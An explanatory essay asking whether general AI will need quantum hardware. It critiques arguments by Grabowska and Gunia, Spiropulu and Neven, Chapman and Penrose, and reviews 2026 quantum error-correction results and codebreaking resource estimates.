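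If quantum computers could solve the halting problem, a classical machine couldn't simulate them even slowly, and the argument that classical computers are sufficient for general AI would fail. Some people have defended this idea because an amplitude can be a number with infinitely many digits, so in theory a single qubit could hold the answers to every case of the halting problem, one per digit.

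In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) explain why nobody could use such a qubit. A finite region of space can contain only a finite amount of information, no instrument can prepare or measure an amplitude with infinite precision, and one qubit can yield at most one bit, by Holevo's theorem. Other designs for hypercomputers also rely on something infinite, such as infinitely many steps in a finite time, or on speculative changes to the laws of physics.

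Grabowska and Gunia favour the modest physical Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. They treat it as a scientific claim that a discovery in physics could refute. For quantum computers as they are usually understood, though, the simulation argument already settles the question, because a Turing machine can compute what a quantum computer's gates do if people can specify them.

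### From "no new functions" to "no contribution"

Grabowska and Gunia draw a much stronger conclusion about superintelligence. Their main argument has five steps:

1. Since the 1960s, people have linked the creation of superintelligence to growth in computing power.
2. The power of classical computers is limited.
3. Some researchers have argued that quantum computers can exceed those limits, and might therefore help to create superintelligence.
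4. Mathematics and physics impose limits on computation that apply to every machine, including quantum ones.
5. Quantum computers therefore cannot contribute to the creation of superintelligence.

The argument for step 4 is strong if it is about which functions a machine can compute at all. But steps 1 and 2 are about speed and memory, so step 5 doesn't follow. A 1950s computer with unlimited time and tape could compute every function that a modern GPU cluster can, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that GPUs could not have contributed to AI.

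Grabowska and Gunia again confuse slow with impossible when they write that before Shor's algorithm, factoring was "impossible to solve in finite time on any machine". Dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on always finds a factor eventually, but Shor provided an efficient method.

They make a better case when they turn to speed. Quantum computers offer exponential speedups only for special problems, and most theorists think that these don't include the NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a classical computer can check efficiently, and the NP-complete ones, which include many scheduling problems, are the hardest in it. (Grabowska and Gunia also say at one point that NP doesn't overlap with the problems that quantum computers solve efficiently. It does, and factoring is in both.)

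They also look at reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Several studies found that quantum methods could quadratically speed up an agent's decisions. But the agent still has to interact with its surroundings, and the number of interactions it needs limits how quickly it learns. A robot that needs 100,000 attempts to learn to walk has to make those attempts, however quickly it chooses each movement.

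The paper gives three versions of its conclusion, which differ in strength. It says in the introduction that quantum computers "cannot contribute" to superintelligence, in the section on computability that there is insufficient evidence that they could, and in the abstract only that superintelligence will not come solely through quantum technologies. The evidence supports the second version. The third is easy to accept, but it could be true even if superintelligence depended on a quantum processor.

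Grabowska and Gunia remove one reason to expect AI to need quantum hardware, but they do not show that classical computers are sufficient. They regard it as an open question whether any computer can reproduce general reasoning, and in 2024 they saw no evidence that AI algorithms were close to doing so.

### Possible in principle but too slow

Even if these arguments are correct, general AI might run too slowly on a classical computer to be usable, while a quantum computer could run it at a reasonable speed.

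General AI would depend on quantum computers only if general intelligence required solving problems that have a fast quantum algorithm but no known fast classical one, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules. Classical chips are enough if good classical algorithms exist for everything it needs. If it needs exact solutions to large NP-complete problems, quantum computers probably wouldn't make it possible, because nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for those either.

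Human thinking doesn't seem to rely on solving problems of this kind. Grabowska and Gunia cite Scott Aaronson's observation that people are not especially good at the tasks quantum computers excel at. Most people would struggle to factor a six-digit number, which a phone can do instantly. It is also not obvious how our ancestors' survival would have depended on solving such problems.

AI need not work the way people do, and a smaller quantum speedup, such as the one for blind search, might make a system cheaper to run. But anyone who expects classical AI to be too slow should be able to name the computation that would slow it down, and so far nobody has identified one that general AI clearly can't avoid.

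### AI on classical chips in 2026

The timing argument needs no theory of intelligence. It compares what AI on classical chips can already do with what quantum computers can do.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 settled a question about quantum machines, and an AI on classical chips found it.

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (July 2026) describes a second result, in which AI agents checked a long technical argument by translating quantum attacks on two common types of encryption into Lean. In this language, a computer can verify every step of a proof. The agents had to connect the mathematics of factoring to a specific circuit with about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. (A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and is among the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine.) The formal result covers the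 logical circuit but not hardware noise.

AI also helps run quantum hardware. In October 2026, researchers at the company Quantinuum tested neural networks that identify errors in a quantum computer. The networks use an architecture related to that of language models.

Three technical achievements show that classical systems can already contribute to research at a high level, though these achievements don't amount to general AI. No quantum computer has yet made a comparable contribution to AI.

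### Quantum hardware in 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, one of the most accurate quantum computers, has 98 physical qubits, each a single charged atom. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) found that its two-qubit gates typically fail about 8 times in 10,000.

Error correction can now achieve much lower error rates than that. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in groups of 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits on Helios. The error rate per round of checks fell from 550 in a million to 38 and then to about 5. Each larger group reduced the errors roughly twelvefold, and the threshold theorem predicts this kind of reduction when the hardware is good enough. Hughes (2026) reported the result in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

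The lowest figure comes from only 3 failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The experiment also only preserved a logical qubit and did not compute with it. When Lavasani and colleagues applied gates to two logical qubits, using 37 physical qubits for each, they measured about 70 errors per million operations. These were all Clifford gates, a limited set that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Helios has too few qubits to repeat the test with 73 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

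If the twelvefold improvement continued, four more steps would bring the error rate below one in a billion. The logical qubit would then use 337 physical qubits, more than three times as many as Helios has. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports a test on Helios of a denser code, which stored two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, but their error rate was about nine times that of the 73-qubit group.

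Other groups ran more logical qubits with weaker protection. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The company Infleqtion used 30, but its code detects errors and can't correct them, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. Martiel and colleagues also used error detection for their 64-qubit ring.

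| Experiment | Encoded qubits | Physical qubits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum, storage | 1 | 73 | Performed no computation |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase | 12 | 97 | Not fault-tolerant from start to finish |
| Infleqtion | 30 | 80 | Detects errors without correcting them |
| IBM and partners | 64 | 76 | Discards every run with a detected error |

The number of encoded qubits is therefore a poor guide to progress. Martiel and colleagues could keep only about one run in 2,600. With a circuit twice as large and the same error rates, they would keep about one in 7 million, so error detection alone can't support long computations. Their circuit was also a benchmark with no practical use.

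IBM says that researchers achieved quantum advantage in 2026, meaning that a quantum computer outperformed the best current classical methods at some computation. The company now wants to show an effect on industry by 2028. In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, Vellante (2026) thinks it is generally accepted that quantum advantage has been achieved, but expects the effect on industry to be years away.

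IBM has published a roadmap with targets that outsiders can check. Its Nighthawk processor is supposed to run circuits of 7,500 gates in 2026 and 15,000 in 2028. Starling, due in 2029, would be its first fault-tolerant machine, with 200 logical qubits and circuits of 100 million gates. Blue Jay would follow in 2033 or later, with 2,000 logical qubits and 1 billion gates. The hardest part of the plan is going from 15,000 gates to 100 million in about a year, because error correction has to work throughout a large machine.

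The US defence research agency DARPA is testing such plans in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October 2026, it moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to the final stage, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*. Atom Computing said the stage could bring it up to $300 million. IBM (2026) says that independent experts will extensively test its hardware and designs to determine whether it can build a fault-tolerant machine. DARPA considers the plans in the final stage worth testing, but their selection does not show that they will work. The US government expects mostly scientific uses, and *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) gives chemistry, materials science and physics as examples.

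### How large a machine would have to be to break encryption

Breaking encryption is a useful test of quantum hardware because the task is precise and anyone can check the answer. RSA-2048 is an encryption standard that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number, which has about 617 digits. The best classical method would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need more than 160 million years.

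Researchers have lowered their estimates of the quantum computer needed for factoring much faster than engineers have built larger machines. In 2012, the estimate was a billion physical qubits. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the company reduced it to 20 million in 2019 and to one million, running for a week, in 2025. The latest reduction came partly from using approximate instead of exact arithmetic, and partly from packing idle logical qubits three times as densely. In 2025, machines with suitable error rates had only 100 to 1,000 qubits.

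Several papers in 2026 lowered these estimates further. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* keeps the million qubits but cuts the time to 2.66 days. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alice & Bob, cuts the number of qubits to fewer than 23,000 by using a special kind called cat qubits. A cat qubit almost never flips between 0 and 1 by accident, so most of the error correction can go toward the other type of error, a changed sign.

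Elliptic-curve keys, which protect Bitcoin among other things, would be easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper led by Google researchers, estimates that breaking them would take about half a million physical qubits. It also discusses Pinnacle, a design that could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | What the hardware must do |
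|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Match the hardware model behind Google's 2025 estimate |
| Pinnacle | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Connect each qubit to ten others |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Avoid accidental flips for about 100 years |
| Google-led team | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Connect each qubit to four neighbours |
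| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour | Avoid accidental flips, as above |

The lowest estimates depend on the most demanding assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even their easiest benchmark requires cat qubits to resist flips for about two months, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits resisted flips for only about an hour, an extra layer of error correction would raise the RSA-2048 estimate to about 45,000.

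The RSA-2048 design by Pappalardo and colleagues uses 1,433 logical qubits and about 760 million Toffoli gates per run, and needs nearly ten runs on average. IBM's planned Starling machine would have only 200 logical qubits and couldn't run enough gates for this. It might just manage the 90 million Toffoli gates in the Google-led design for attacking elliptic curves, but that design uses up to 1,200 logical qubits. Blue Jay is the first machine on IBM's roadmap that comes close to the requirements for either attack, and IBM doesn't expect to deliver it before 2033.

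A rapid improvement in qubits or algorithms could bring this date forward, and the estimates have fallen before, which is a good reason not to rule that out. But a machine that can break encryption won't necessarily help with AI. For a quantum computer to be part of the first general AI, engineers would have to build a large enough machine, researchers would have to find an important AI task on which it beats GPUs, and developers would have to include it in their system, all before a purely classical system achieved general AI. So the timing argument is still fairly strong even if general AI takes until the late 2030s.

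### A market on quantum codebreakers and AI mathematicians

In December 2025, bettors in Manifold's prediction market *Which arrives first* gave a 74% chance that an autonomous AI mathematician would come first, 15% that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 would, and 11% that neither would arrive by 2040. These odds are little more than the opinions of seven traders.

The quantum side wins if a quantum computer publicly factors the RSA-2048 number and others verify the result. The AI side wins if a model can autonomously write, for less than $100,000, papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Neither event would mean that general AI had arrived, since an AI could be an excellent mathematician and still fail at much other intellectual work.

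The odds predate the mathematical results of 2026, when AI systems proved important conjectures, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The quality of the mathematics is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Doubts about whether the AI worked autonomously and stayed within the budget could still delay a decision, because in many such cases people chose the problem and prompted the model, and the cost of a proof is often unclear. Quantum computers still have at most a hundredth of the qubits required. On this evidence, a 15% chance for the quantum computer now looks too high.

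Other Manifold markets show how rough such figures are. In December 2025, three questions on almost the same event, a quantum computer breaking RSA by 2030, stood at 7%, 18% and 33%. Companion markets to the 7% question stood at 45% for 2035 and 78% for 2050. By May 2026, Manifold's *Q-Day before 2030?*, with 88 traders, was at 18%. That market also counts a break of elliptic-curve encryption, which should be easier.

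### After the first general AI

Later general AI may run on different hardware from the first. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which transistors replaced after becoming cheaper and more reliable. Similarly, the first general AI could run on classical chips, and later systems could use both classical and quantum processors.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads SingularityNET, argues that a machine capable of large-scale attacks on encryption could also run meaningful quantum-enhanced AI, according to The Quantum Insider's *Is There a Silver Lining Behind The Looming Dark Clouds*. Both uses may need logical qubits in the low thousands. But a machine large enough to run a quantum AI algorithm is only useful for that purpose if the algorithm beats its classical competitors. Researchers have worked out the circuits for codebreaking in detail and know of no classical method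 that comes close. The Quantum Insider describes machine learning as a more speculative use.

AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up quantum engineering. Error correction, for instance, requires a classical program called a decoder that identifies errors from each round of checks. If the decoder falls behind, the quantum computer has to pause. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural-network decoders on simulated data from Helios. The networks processed a round in a few hundred microseconds, about ten times faster than the machine produced new data.

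The two networks were not clearly better than conventional software. With groups of 73 qubits, they made 3 and 5 errors in 29,000 runs, compared with 3 for the most accurate conventional decoder. With groups of 37, they made 37 and 29 errors in 21,600 runs, compared with 17. Another conventional decoder made 18 and could also keep up with the machine. AI was a practical alternative in this experiment, but Quantinuum could have used conventional software instead.

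Stronger AI may do much more, such as designing better codes, finding materials for longer-lived qubits or reducing the number of gates in an algorithm. It could bring a machine like Blue Jay forward by years. But the AI doing this work would run on classical chips, so very capable classical AI would exist before any quantum computer it helped to bring forward. The same AI could also design better GPUs and find faster classical algorithms, which would raise the standard a quantum processor has to beat.

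## The view that advanced AI will come to include quantum processors

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay in the journal Daedalus, makes the fullest case that later AI systems will include quantum processors. Hartmut Neven is a vice president of engineering at Google, where he founded the quantum laboratory in 2012 and now leads it. Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at Caltech and a co-founder of Bohr Quantum Technology, a quantum-networking startup. Both have a commercial interest in the prediction coming true, although Google also designs classical AI chips and could profit whether or not it does.

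Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI and quantum computing will merge into "Quantum AI", which they define as AI with access to quantum computational resources. They argue that it would have abilities no AI on purely classical hardware could have. Most of their examples come from physics, chemistry and factoring. They do not say that the first general AI will need a quantum computer.

Their definition is broad enough to include a classical language model that uses a quantum computer over the internet, even though that computer is only an outside tool.

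### From what physics allows to what AI will use

The most general argument in the essay has four steps:

1. Information always has to take the form of some arrangement of matter.
2. The laws of physics therefore determine which operations a computer can perform.
3. Quantum physics allows a richer set of operations than classical computers use.
4. The most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows.

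Spiropulu and Neven add that this set might one day include operations based on quantum gravity, if physicists discover that these make computers more powerful.

The first three steps are sound, though the richer operations are more useful for some tasks than others. The fourth is a prediction about what engineers will build and customers will pay for, which can't be established from physics alone. Supersonic passenger flight is also physically possible, and Concorde provided it from 1976 to 2003, but airlines went back to slower planes because they are cheaper to run.

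A better defence of the fourth step is that adding a quantum processor to an AI takes nothing away from it. Spiropulu and Neven compare two AI systems, one of which can also use a quantum machine to find better solutions to optimisation problems, and conclude that this one would be more valuable. That is true if the quantum machine is free. But suppose a company that can afford 10,000 GPUs buys only 9,000 and spends the rest of the money on a quantum processor, which does 2% of the AI's work instantly. The 9,000 GPUs would need about 9% more time for the remaining work than 10,000 would have needed for all of it. The quantum processor would have to do 10% of the work for the company to break even.

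This calculation doesn't apply if the quantum processor does something valuable that no number of GPUs could do. The argument from physics therefore requires examples of such tasks that matter to an AI's owners.

The human brain may be a counterexample to the fourth step. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to exploit quantum operations, yet most neuroscientists think the brain does not use them. Spiropulu and Neven would probably not accept this example, because they take seriously the idea that consciousness arises from quantum processes.

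Even if the fourth step is right, advanced AI might use quantum processors without depending on them. If the processors only halved the cost of training, developers could still train the same AI on classical computers at twice the cost.

### Quantum versions of machine-learning methods

Spiropulu and Neven joke that anyone can put a Q in front of a popular machine-learning method's acronym and find a paper on the quantum version. Below is a simplified version of their table of the main candidates and the problems they see in each.

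| Task | Quantum method | Possible gain | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Several optimisation algorithms | Finds good parameters faster and gets stuck less often | Speedups well beyond quadratic are established only for very specific problems |
| Generating images or other data | Quantum generative models | Richer patterns and better samples | No established practical advantage |
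| Classification | Quantum kernels, which compare data points by encoding them in quantum states | Comparisons that classical computers can't make efficiently | Encoding the data, and showing an advantage on real data |
| Linear regression | HHL, an algorithm for systems of linear equations | Exponential speedup | Moving data in and out, and sensitivity to the properties of the matrix |
| Reducing the number of variables | Quantum principal component analysis | Exponential speedup | Moving data in and out |
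| Searching data and detecting rare events | Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search | Quadratic speedup | Needs an efficient way to check each item, and pays off only in long runs |
| Pattern matching | Algorithms that find how far one pattern has shifted from another | Speedup greater than any fixed power | The problem may not occur naturally |

Both exponential speedups for common tasks have the problem of moving data in and out. HHL, for example, stores its solution in amplitudes, and a measurement reveals only a few bits about them. Grover's algorithm applies more widely, but its speedup is only quadratic. The generative methods are new kinds of model, so they would not make an existing language model run faster.

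Spiropulu and Neven ask whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice and answer, "We don't know yet." They point out that machine learning is an experimental field. Researchers learned that neural networks work by experimenting with them, and theorists still can't fully explain why they work so well. The perceptron, an early neural network, dates from 1957, but neural networks became powerful only after decades of progress in classical hardware. Quantum methods might also surprise everyone once there are machines large enough to test them on useful amounts of data.

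This is a good reason to keep testing the methods, but only weak evidence that they will succeed. Neural networks worked once hardware improved, but other ideas that seemed to need only better hardware may have failed. Spiropulu and Neven also take confidence from early experiments on small quantum processors. Such experiments can show that a method gives correct answers, but not that it will beat a GPU on a large problem, because that depends on how the running time and the errors grow with the size of the problem.

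Games are one of their more speculative examples. Choosing a move is a kind of optimisation, so they find it plausible that a quantum AI could one day beat a purely classical one at chess or Go. A full quadratic speedup over brute-force search would let a program look about twice as far ahead in the same number of steps. But the best classical programs don't use brute force, and a quantum step may take much longer than a classical one.

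### AI's demand for chips and electricity

The energy argument for quantum processors starts from a real problem, the amount of electricity that data centres use. Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026) reports that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that the International Energy Agency expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much as a nuclear power plant produces in ten hours.

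They hope quantum computers could reduce this by storing huge amounts of training data in superposition and training models in far fewer steps. The plan relies on quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that would let a quantum computer read stored data in superposition. They call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational", which means the savings are aspirational as well.

Andrew Dzurak, founder of the Australian startup Diraq, expects quantum computers to take over a considerable share of AI computing within five years, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Quantumcomputer verbruikt minder dan 20 kilowatt en moet AI-datacenters zuiniger maken* (2026). He told the news agency AFP that they could curb AI's energy use, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Could Solve AI Energy Drain, Says Tech Founder* (2026) recounts. He thinks AI uses so much power partly because it works on problems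 that suit quantum computers better. In November 2026, AFP reported that Diraq was testing a small quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney, the first trial of its kind with a silicon-based machine.

The machine in Sydney has eight qubits and draws just under 20 kilowatts, enough to run more than two dozen high-end GPUs. Eight qubits have 256 amplitudes, which take up 4 kilobytes, so a phone could simulate them. The trial can show that a quantum computer and its cooling system fit into an ordinary data centre, but not that the machine saves energy on AI.

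Diraq wants to put 2 million qubits on one chip by 2031 and run them on a few hundred kilowatts. The power per qubit would have to fall from about 2.5 kilowatts to a fraction of a watt. Much of that reduction may be feasible, because one cooling system can serve many qubits. But the quantum researcher Raja Yehia told Physics Today that the control electronics may become the largest consumer of power in machines with thousands or millions of qubits.

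A low-power quantum computer would make AI more efficient only if it were also fast enough, since energy is power multiplied by time. IBM's planned 2-megawatt Blue Jay would use less energy than a 100-megawatt GPU cluster on any job it finished in less than 50 times the cluster's time. The saving could be enormous for a molecular simulation that would take the cluster centuries. But nobody has shown that a quantum computer would come anywhere near that limit on the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. The other uses Dzurak names, in medicines, batteries and the chemical industry, are much better candidates for such savings.

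Independent estimates give no reason to assume that large quantum computers will use little energy. In 2023, Edward Parker of the research organisation RAND calculated that a machine with 20 million superconducting qubits would use 890 megawatt-hours to break one RSA-2048 key, about 9% of Spiropulu and Neven's figure for training a language model. Later designs need far fewer qubits but often run for longer, which cancels out part of the energy saving.

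Olivier Ezratty, a quantum engineer, made rough projections of the power that six companies' designs would need if each were enlarged to 4,000 logical qubits. They ranged from less than 1 megawatt to more than 100, and most were comparable to the power used by today's top supercomputers. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory projected that data centres combining quantum and classical machines would need about as much power in the 2040s as data centres do now, to within an order of magnitude. Because the designs differ a hundredfold, any claim about energy use has to specify the design. The uncertainty is large enough that Fletcher, in *Is AI or quantum computing more energy intensive?*, calls comparing the two "impossibly difficult".

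Some theoretical work supports the hope. Jayne Thompson and her colleagues calculated the least energy that any classical machine would need for certain tasks in which an agent keeps responding to its surroundings, then designed quantum machines that could use less, according to CQT, a quantum research centre in Singapore. But the result is about ideal machines. Each operation on a modern GPU uses hundreds of millions of times the physical minimum for erasing one bit, so engineers can make classical chips much more efficient before they reach any such limit.

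Companies that sell quantum computers tend to be more confident. Saraiva, who heads solid-state theory at Diraq, argues in the company's article *AI hardware* that only quantum computing offers computing power that grows exponentially, as AI's demands do. But only the number of amplitudes grows that way; the amount of useful work generally does not. Baratz (2026), chief executive of D-Wave, which makes quantum annealers, presents quantum computing as a practical alternative to data centres in space in *Space Isn’t the Only Way To Address AI’s Energy Challenge*. Diraq itself warns in *Scaling Quantum While Avoiding Energy Crises* that power-hungry quantum designs would compete with AI for limited electricity.

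If quantum computers remain scientific instruments, they will have little effect on AI's energy use. Ezratty notes that research supercomputers use very little electricity compared with commercial data centres. If quantum computers make AI cheaper to run, companies may run more of it.

### How entanglement helps separated agents coordinate

Spiropulu and Neven also argue that entanglement would help AI agents coordinate when they have no time to communicate. They mention bridge, blackjack, trading on distant stock exchanges, and neural networks spread over several locations.

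A standard result in quantum theory shows how this works. Suppose one trading program is in New York and another in London. Each sees a random local signal, 0 or 1, and must immediately buy or sell. To succeed, they must make the same choice, unless both signals are 1, in which case they must make opposite choices. If they agree to always buy, they succeed in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time, which is the best any classical plan can do.

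Suppose each program also holds one qubit of an entangled pair with equal amplitudes for 00 and 11. Each program rotates its qubit's amplitudes by an angle that depends on its own signal, measures the qubit, and buys if the result is 0 or sells if it is 1. If the two angles differ by θ, the programs make the same choice with probability cos²θ. New York uses 0° for signal 0 and 45° for signal 1, while London uses 22.5° and −22.5°.

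| New York's signal | London's signal | Difference between angles | Same choice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5° | 85% | 85% |
| 0 | 1 | 22.5° | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5° | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 67.5° | 15% | 85% |

The programs now succeed 85% of the time, but neither has sent the other a message. Whatever angle the London program uses, New York's qubit gives 0 and 1 equally often, so the New York program gets no information about London's signal. The pattern appears only when someone compares the two sets of results.

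If the programs had time to send an ordinary message, they could succeed every time. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, so entanglement is useful here only for decisions that can't wait that long. Each decision also uses up one entangled pair, which someone has to deliver and store beforehand.

These limits make entanglement less useful for training an AI across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of information about the model's parameters. Entanglement alone can't transmit that information. Spiropulu and Neven separately propose that the data centres send each other light in a superposition of many configurations, which could greatly reduce the communication needed for some classification problems. But the light is itself a message that travels no faster than any other light, and the receiver can read only a limited number of bits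 from it.

### A forecast for AI's hundredth birthday

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become Quantum AI by the time it is a hundred years old. Their timeline of the field starts in 1950, so that would be by 2050. In the caption, they expect the merger "well before" then. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many historians treat as the start of AI research, would move the date to 2056.

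The forecast is almost certain to come true under its proponents' own definition. Companies already offer quantum computers through the cloud, and an AI agent that can write and submit a program has access to them. A more informative forecast would be that the leading AI systems of 2050 will regularly use quantum processors for valuable work that classical machines can't do at a reasonable cost.

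Even this is plausible, especially for AI that does research in chemistry or physics. If IBM delivers Blue Jay in 2033, engineers will have 17 years to improve on it before the deadline. It is less certain whether quantum processors will do enough of an AI's work to be part of the system or will remain specialised instruments that it uses occasionally.

### Earlier predictions

The idea that quantum computers might contribute to advanced AI is much older than today's language models. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions them only in a note on how computers might continue to improve. Bostrom writes that in the longer term one has to consider molecular nanotechnology and "maybe quantum computing". A draft from the previous year (Bostrom, 1997) listed quantum computing without the "maybe".

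Bostrom's forecast did not rely on quantum hardware, and he assumed that quantum effects play no important role in human thinking. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and concluded that a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the brain would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. A more optimistic estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴. He extended Moore's law, the trend of steadily faster chips, and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

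Classical supercomputers have since passed both figures. JUPITER can perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, ten times Bostrom's higher estimate. His paper is therefore better evidence for the view that classical chips suffice than for the view that AI needs quantum ones.

Peter Chapman made a much stronger claim while he was chief executive of IonQ, which builds quantum computers. In 2019, GeekWire reported that he believed they were the only path to strong, human-like AI. He was slightly more cautious in a 2020 interview, VentureBeat's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*, where he called it "likely" that strong AI is quantum mechanical. The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* restated this as a claim that developers will probably need quantum computers to create strong AI.

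Chapman argued that the brain is an electrochemical computer, and that classical machines will never be powerful enough to simulate the chemistry inside its neurons. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that a simulation of nature had better be quantum mechanical. Feynman's point supports using quantum computers to simulate molecules, but it supports Chapman's conclusion only if an AI has to reproduce the brain's chemistry in detail. Bostrom had already argued that much simpler artificial neurons would probably be enough.

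Chapman also told VentureBeat that artificial neural networks had achieved "very limited success". The most capable AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks that run on classical chips and do not simulate brain chemistry. He was much less certain about machine learning, the method behind these systems, and said he had not spent enough time on it to understand whether quantum computers would help.

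## The view that minds need quantum processes

Peter Chapman expected strong AI to need quantum computers because simulating the brain's chemistry takes so much computing power. Other arguments for quantum hardware rest on claims about what a mind is. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, holds that human understanding is beyond any computer. David Pearce, a British philosopher, holds that a classical machine can't combine many small experiences into one mind, and that this limits what the machine can do. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues propose that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a superposition forms.

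Penrose and Pearce imply that classical AI will be worse than people at certain kinds of work. Neven and colleagues' theory allows a classical machine to be highly intelligent without being conscious, so it does not imply this.

### Gödel's theorem and human understanding

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer could list its theorems one by one. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, G would be false. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

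Penrose applied this to minds in his books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer program could establish exactly the mathematical truths that people can. The program would amount to a formal system F.
2. Human mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths once people have corrected their slips.
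3. By following Gödel's reasoning, people can see that the statement G for this system is true.
4. F can't prove G, so people can establish something that the program can't.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding.

Most logicians reject the argument, usually because of step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, meaning that F never proves two statements that contradict each other. F can prove that conditional statement too. To establish G itself, which F cannot do, people would have to know that F is consistent. Here F is a program that captures everything human mathematicians can do. It might be billions of lines long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to an earlier version of the argument.

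Step 2 is doubtful too. Gottlob Frege spent two decades on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that its axioms led to a contradiction. Penrose replies that people correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. But a program can also correct its errors. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and a program that guesses, checks and sometimes gets things wrong need not be consistent. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1947, saying that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

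In 1994, Penrose added a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to examine F. He supposed that people believe they are sound and equivalent to F, and he derived a contradiction from these beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that certainty about one's own soundness is enough to cause the contradiction, even for a reasoner who is not a machine. If so, people should give up that certainty, and they may still be machines.

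It is also hard to name a task at which a computer would fail. AI on classical chips has already proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This suggests that Penrose's limit, if it exists, may never matter for the mathematics people do. It doesn't refute him, because a program that searches all possible proofs would eventually find any particular one.

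### New physics in microtubules

The known laws of physics appear to be computable, so Penrose needed a process that isn't. He proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of matter collapses by itself after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the arrangements. Superpositions involving more matter collapse sooner. In his theory, the outcome is neither random nor computable, and each collapse produces a moment of experience.

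Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules. These are hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that support cells and serve as tracks for moving material around. In Penrose and Hameroff's joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the tubulin proteins that make up microtubules act as qubits and collapse together.

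The original version of Orch OR set the time to collapse at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that with this time the formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in superposition, out of roughly 10¹⁹ in the brain. A later version allows collapses after a ten-millionth of a second, which would require about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Nobody has observed a collapse caused by gravity, and Neven and colleagues note that the first experiments to look for such collapses did not detect any.

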